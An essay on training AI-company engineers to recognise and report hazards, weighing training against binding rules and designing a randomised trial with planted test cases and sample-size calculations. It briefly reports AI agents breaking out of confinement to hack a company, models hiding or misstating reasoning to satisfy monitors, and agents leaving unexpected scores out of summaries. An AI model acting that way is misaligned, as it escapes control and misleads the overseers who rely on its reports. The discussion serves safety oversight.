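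An incident in July 2026 suggests that recognising a problem may be easier than acting on it. AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their opinion piece, Koch and his co-writers argue that OpenAI had failed to monitor the agents' reasoning even after catching them breaking out of confinement. If they are right, OpenAI staff already had a warning sign. Staff would have needed a rule about what to do next, and better training in recognising hazards would have achieved little.

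AI tests can also mislead in a way most laboratory tests don't. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misstate their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. A reassuring score from such a model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and engineers should learn to take unexpectedly high scores seriously without treating unexpectedly low ones as proof of safety.

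The largest difference may be that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. The engineer in the example might never open the test results, because an AI agent could run the tests and give her a summary that leaves out the unexpected score. The people who set the agents' goals, choose the tests and approve releases then make more of the important decisions, so they should get the most training. The company could also instruct its agents to send any unexpected score straight to the named recipient, and check regularly that they do.

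In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), several developers who use AI coding assistants said that pressure to ship code quickly discouraged the extra effort needed to use these tools securely. The paper argues that individual vigilance is not a sustainable substitute for organisational support. It deals with ordinary software security, but a rushed engineer is even less likely to spot a hazard in work she didn't do herself.

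### Does training take the place of binding rules?

Critics can object that courses let companies look responsible while avoiding enforceable rules. Recent events give them reason to worry. In September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which AI companies would largely police themselves, and President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", as Koch and his co-writers recount. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an assessment of nine companies in which protection against existential risk was the weakest category. The institute that made the assessment campaigns on that risk, so it isn't neutral, but companies can still drop voluntary courses as easily as voluntary pledges.

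Training can also shift responsibility onto people who have little protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A course on reporting would not have given them legal protection.

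Supporters of training can reply that rules such as New York's reporting deadline depend on people who can apply them. An engineer would need hardly any judgement to follow a rule that required an independent check of any score above a fixed limit. She would need judgement if the score was strange but below the limit, or came from a test the rule didn't cover.

The reply shows that rules and training can work together, but not that companies will accept both. A regulator could deal with the objection by refusing to count training as a substitute for any legal duty. It would also help to check whether companies cite their own courses when they lobby against a bill. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, makes the related point that a good safety culture can allow a junior operator to overrule a senior one in an emergency, but that managers can't simply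 put such a culture in place.

### Could training spread dangerous ideas?

A course on how a technology could be misused might teach people to misuse it. An AI company that asked hundreds of engineers to look for the worst uses of a new model could end up with its own version of the drug company's list of toxic molecules. One careless or malicious employee could then leak it.

Most of what the engineer needs to learn involves no dangerous detail. She can practice on a case in which a score on a restricted test has doubled, without being told what the test measures or how the model did it. Olsen and Lee made up the names, pathogens and settings in their cases, but the problems are still realistic enough to argue about. Only the specialists who interpret the results need the technical content, and they generally have it already.

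This only partly answers the objection. If the cases are too vague, engineers may not recognise a real one, and the drug company's scientists learned most from the exercise that produced the list. Companies could restrict such exercises to a small group working with the security team, and delete anything dangerous afterwards. They should also protect the reports, because a complete file of engineers' concerns would be a useful guide for an attacker.

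### A trial with planted test cases

A company, or preferably several, could test whether training works by randomly choosing which teams receive it and later presenting everyone with a realistic but fake hazard. All teams might take the usual yearly module, with half also getting six weeks of case practice and a reporting rehearsal. Assigning whole teams, as Plemmons and colleagues did with laboratories, should limit how far the lessons spread to untrained engineers.

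Some weeks later, each engineer would find a planted result in her normal work, similar to the one in the example. Her report is correct if she tells the named recipient within a day and says what she saw. Staff should know in advance that planted cases will appear during the year, and nobody should use the results to judge an individual's performance. The recipient needs a quick way to identify a planted case, so that it doesn't delay a real release or distract from a real hazard.

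The number of people required depends on the size of the improvement worth detecting. Suppose, for illustration, that training raises the share of engineers who would report correctly from 15% to 30%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (a multiplier of 1.96) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (a multiplier of 0.84).

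The other ingredient is chance variation. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p). If training made no difference, both groups would share the average rate of 22.5%. If it worked, they would have rates of 15% and 30%. The formula uses both possibilities:

people per group = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.225 × 0.775) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)²

The first square root is about 0.591 and the second about 0.581, so the top line comes to about 2.71. Dividing by 0.0225 gives just over 120, which rounds up to 121 people in each group.

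That would be enough if every engineer acted independently. Teammates share a manager and a set of habits, so the tenth member of a team adds less information than a stranger would. The intra-team correlation measures this similarity, from 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they always do the same thing. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of:

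1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

Multiplying 121 by 1.45 gives about 175 people per group. That is 17.5 teams of 10, so the trial needs 18 teams in each group, or 360 engineers in total.

The correlation is the least certain assumption. At 0.2, each group would need 34 teams. If a whole team saw the same planted result, one engineer's report might determine how everyone else responded, and the correlation would approach 1. The trial would then need 121 teams per group, probably more than any company could provide. Giving each engineer a different case at a different time should keep the correlation low, but it also removes some of the group pressure that makes real reporting hard.

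A second hazardous case six months later would test how much of the benefit lasts. Reviewers trained for the BMJ had lost what they gained from training by then. If the trained engineers' lead fell from 15 percentage points to 6, they would have kept 40% of the gain, but a trial of this size would probably miss a 6-point lead, since detecting a rise from 15% to 21% takes about 94 teams per group. Some engineers will also have left, and if each team lost two of its ten members, the trial would need 21 teams per group just to detect the original difference. The untrained engineers will have learned something from their first planted case, which should narrow the gap.

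The trial should also count false alarms. Each engineer could receive a harmless case too, such as a high score that the attached notes fully explain. The table shows two invented outcomes that would look identical if the researchers counted only correct reports.

| 180 engineers in each group | Reported the hazardous case | Reported the harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27 (15%) | 9 (5%) |
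| Trained, with better judgement | 54 (30%) | 9 (5%) |
| Trained, and simply readier to report | 54 (30%) | 36 (20%) |

False alarms matter more at work than in the trial, because real hazards are much rarer than planted ones. If 20 out of 1,000 surprising results were hazardous, the untrained rates would give the recipient 3 correct reports and 49 false alarms. The rates in the bottom row would give 6 and 196. That many false alarms might be acceptable if each takes ten minutes to check, but not if each delays a release by a day.

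Companies may hesitate to let outsiders run such a trial or publish a poor result. The White House accord commits its signatories to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. That evaluator could agree on the analysis with the company beforehand and publish the findings whatever the result. It could also plant a few test cases with the people who receive reports, to see whether a correct report stops a release.
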